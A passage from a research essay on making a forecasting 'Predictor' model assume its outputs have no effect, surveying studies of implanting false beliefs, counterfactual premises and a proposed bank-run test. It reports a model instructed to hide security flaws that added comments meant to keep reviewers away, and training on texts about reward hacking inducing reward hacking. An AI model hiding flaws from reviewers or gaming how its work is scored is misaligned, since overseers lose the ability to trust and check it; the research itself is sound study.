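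Slocum and colleagues also put disclaimers at the top of their training documents, but these weakened the model's belief in only the most outlandish false claims. It worked better to train a model on conversations that each began with a system prompt stating the false claims and telling the model to act as if they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer expressed the false belief. Their explanation is that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction gave only partial protection when they put it at the top of documents.

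For self-exclusion, this favours stating the assumption as an instruction in the question over training on texts that describe a world where the system has no influence. The comparison is limited, though, because the model in the pretending experiment already had a correct belief to return to. A new Predictor has no record of its own influence, so it may have no correct belief once the assumption is removed.

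It is also unclear whether later models will behave the same way. In the forum discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one commenter argued that implanting beliefs seems to work for surprising reasons and is therefore less likely to keep working. But Slocum and colleagues tested models from 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and found that larger ones held the false facts at least as firmly as smaller ones.

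### Following a premise the model knows to be false

A model must follow a supposition where it applies, as well as keep it out of other answers. To answer "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", a model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this ability in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. They gave each model a premise about cause and effect and then asked a yes-or-no question, so guessing would be right half the time.

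| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Heavy rain expands deserts. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% |
| Has no bearing on the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

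Further training of GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90%, but hardly helped when the premise contradicted what the model had already learned. The no-effect assumption is a premise of this second kind for any Predictor that has learned how people react to forecasts. A Predictor that ignored the assumption would give the newspaper 0.42 instead of the correct 0.18.

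Some of these errors may be due to the questions. The prompts asked whether one event "logically" causes another, and a careful person might also hesitate over the rain and the cacti. Both models also have successors. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) uses a cleaner design, in which stored knowledge about rain or Paris can't interfere. A model sees pairs of numbers and must predict what the second number in one pair would have been if the first had been different.

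Yamin and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on an artificial set of facts, then trained them further on counterfactual questions. The networks first learned the shortcut of repeating whatever the premise named. To use the Paris example, a network told to suppose that New York is in Canada would say that the Eiffel Tower is in Canada. The networks never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises, although a third of the training examples had one. When the researchers instead mixed counterfactual questions into the original training, accuracy on even the worst category approached 100%, and it rose faster if a special symbol marked those questions. The researchers caution that this kind of training can harm performance on factual tasks.

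The networks are tiny, but the result gives some reason to train a Predictor on questions containing do(...) from the start instead of adding them at the end. It also shows that a network can learn to apply a premise without learning where it stops applying.

*Understanding QA generation* (2026) tests the boundary more directly by asking models for two answers in Bangla, one based on the text they are given and one from their own knowledge. T5 models, an older design, gave worse answers from their own knowledge when the text was counterfactual. The drop was smaller in newer chat-style models. In the bank example, the corresponding error would be a plain forecast that drifts towards 0.18 because the no-effect question appeared beside it.

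False facts learned in training can spread further. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that such training changed a 3-billion-parameter model's unrelated beliefs as well as its related ones, but left an 8-billion-parameter model's unrelated beliefs mostly unchanged. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on a false story about the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages and putting a tag before each training document reduced such mentions without weakening the belief much.

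A compromise between prompting and training is to teach a model to take its facts from a marked block in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) does this with 200 to 500 documents for each fact. The method worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained models still abandoned the facts when someone disputed them over several turns.

### False claims about the model itself

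None of these premises concerns what happens to the model's own answers, but one that Wang and colleagues tested does. They trained a model on documents claiming that human reviewers always ignore code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". If the claim were true, reviewers would ignore some of the code that the model itself writes.

The researchers then instructed the model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. It sometimes added such comments, as though it expected them to keep reviewers away. But when shown the claim beside the truth, it almost always identified the claim as false. It also used the comments when the prompt included the claim. The model was therefore acting on a claim about its own readers that it rejected when asked to judge it. This fits acting as if the claim were true better than it fits a counterfactual question or a false belief. Slocum and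 colleagues implanted the same claim in Llama, which agreed with it in 80% of its answers to open questions after training on 40,000 different documents, and in 50% after the same amount of training on only 2,000 different documents.

Descriptions of a model can also change what it does. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts discussing whether Claude tends to exploit flaws in how people score its work. The texts contained no demonstrations of this behavior, but training on them could make models exploit such flaws more or less often. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, but if the effect is general, a Predictor trained on many descriptions of itself as a system without influence might start to answer like one, whatever its designers put in the questions.

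### A test for a given model

The bank example can serve as a test of which reading fits a particular model. Suppose that the model has learned that a fifth of banks are weak, and that it knows how often weak and sound banks have runs in a quiet month. The test has four steps:

1. Ask how likely a run is if nobody receives the model's answer. The correct figure is 0.18.
2. In a new conversation, ask how likely a run is if the newspaper prints a warning based on the model's answer. The correct figure is 0.66.
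3. Show the model records of 200 similar banks. It produced a warning about each, and a coin toss decided whether the newspaper printed it. Runs followed at 66 of the 100 banks with a printed warning and at 18 of the other 100.
4. Ask both questions again, in new conversations that include the records.

Each attitude predicts a different pattern, except that certainty and a missing variable look alike:

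| Attitude to "my outputs have no effect" | No-effect question, before and after the records | Release question, before and after the records |
|---|---|---|
| Supposes it when asked | 0.18, then 0.18 | 0.66, then 0.66 |
| Believes it, but not with certainty | 0.18, then 0.18 | 0.18, then about 0.66 |
| Believes it with certainty | 0.18, then about 0.42 | 0.18, then about 0.42 |
| Has no variable for its outputs | 0.18, then about 0.42 | 0.18, then about 0.42 |
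| Acts as if it were true | 0.18, then 0.18 | 0.18, then 0.18 |

On the question reading, the two answers differ from the start, and the records do not change the no-effect answer. On the belief reading, the two answers start out equal. The records should correct an ordinary false belief, since they favour an effect by a factor of tens of billions. A system that is certain its warnings have no effect must explain 84 runs at 200 banks some other way. It can conclude that 80% of the banks are weak, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 for both questions. To tell this certainty from a missing variable, the tester can add "if depositors do react to your forecast", since only a system with the variable can use those words.

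A Predictor that supposes correctly might still fail the second step if it underestimates its own influence. Asking it about a rating agency's warning can help show whether the error is specific to its own. A system that has too little information about warnings will give a low figure for the agency's too, whereas one that gives 0.66 for the agency's warning and 0.18 for its own is treating itself as an exception.

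The experiments also suggest that the tester should repeat the questions within a single conversation, to see whether the assumption carries over from one answer to the next, and add a question about something unrelated, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Since models treat the same documents differently in a prompt and in training, the tester should supply the records both ways.

The test needs checking on models whose attitudes are known. Developers could build a false believer by training a model on documents stating that its forecasts never influence anybody, and compare it with a model trained on paired questions with and without the no-effect clause. But *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites findings that training on such documents damages a model's capabilities, so the false believer might give wrong answers about the bank only because it had become worse at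 arithmetic.
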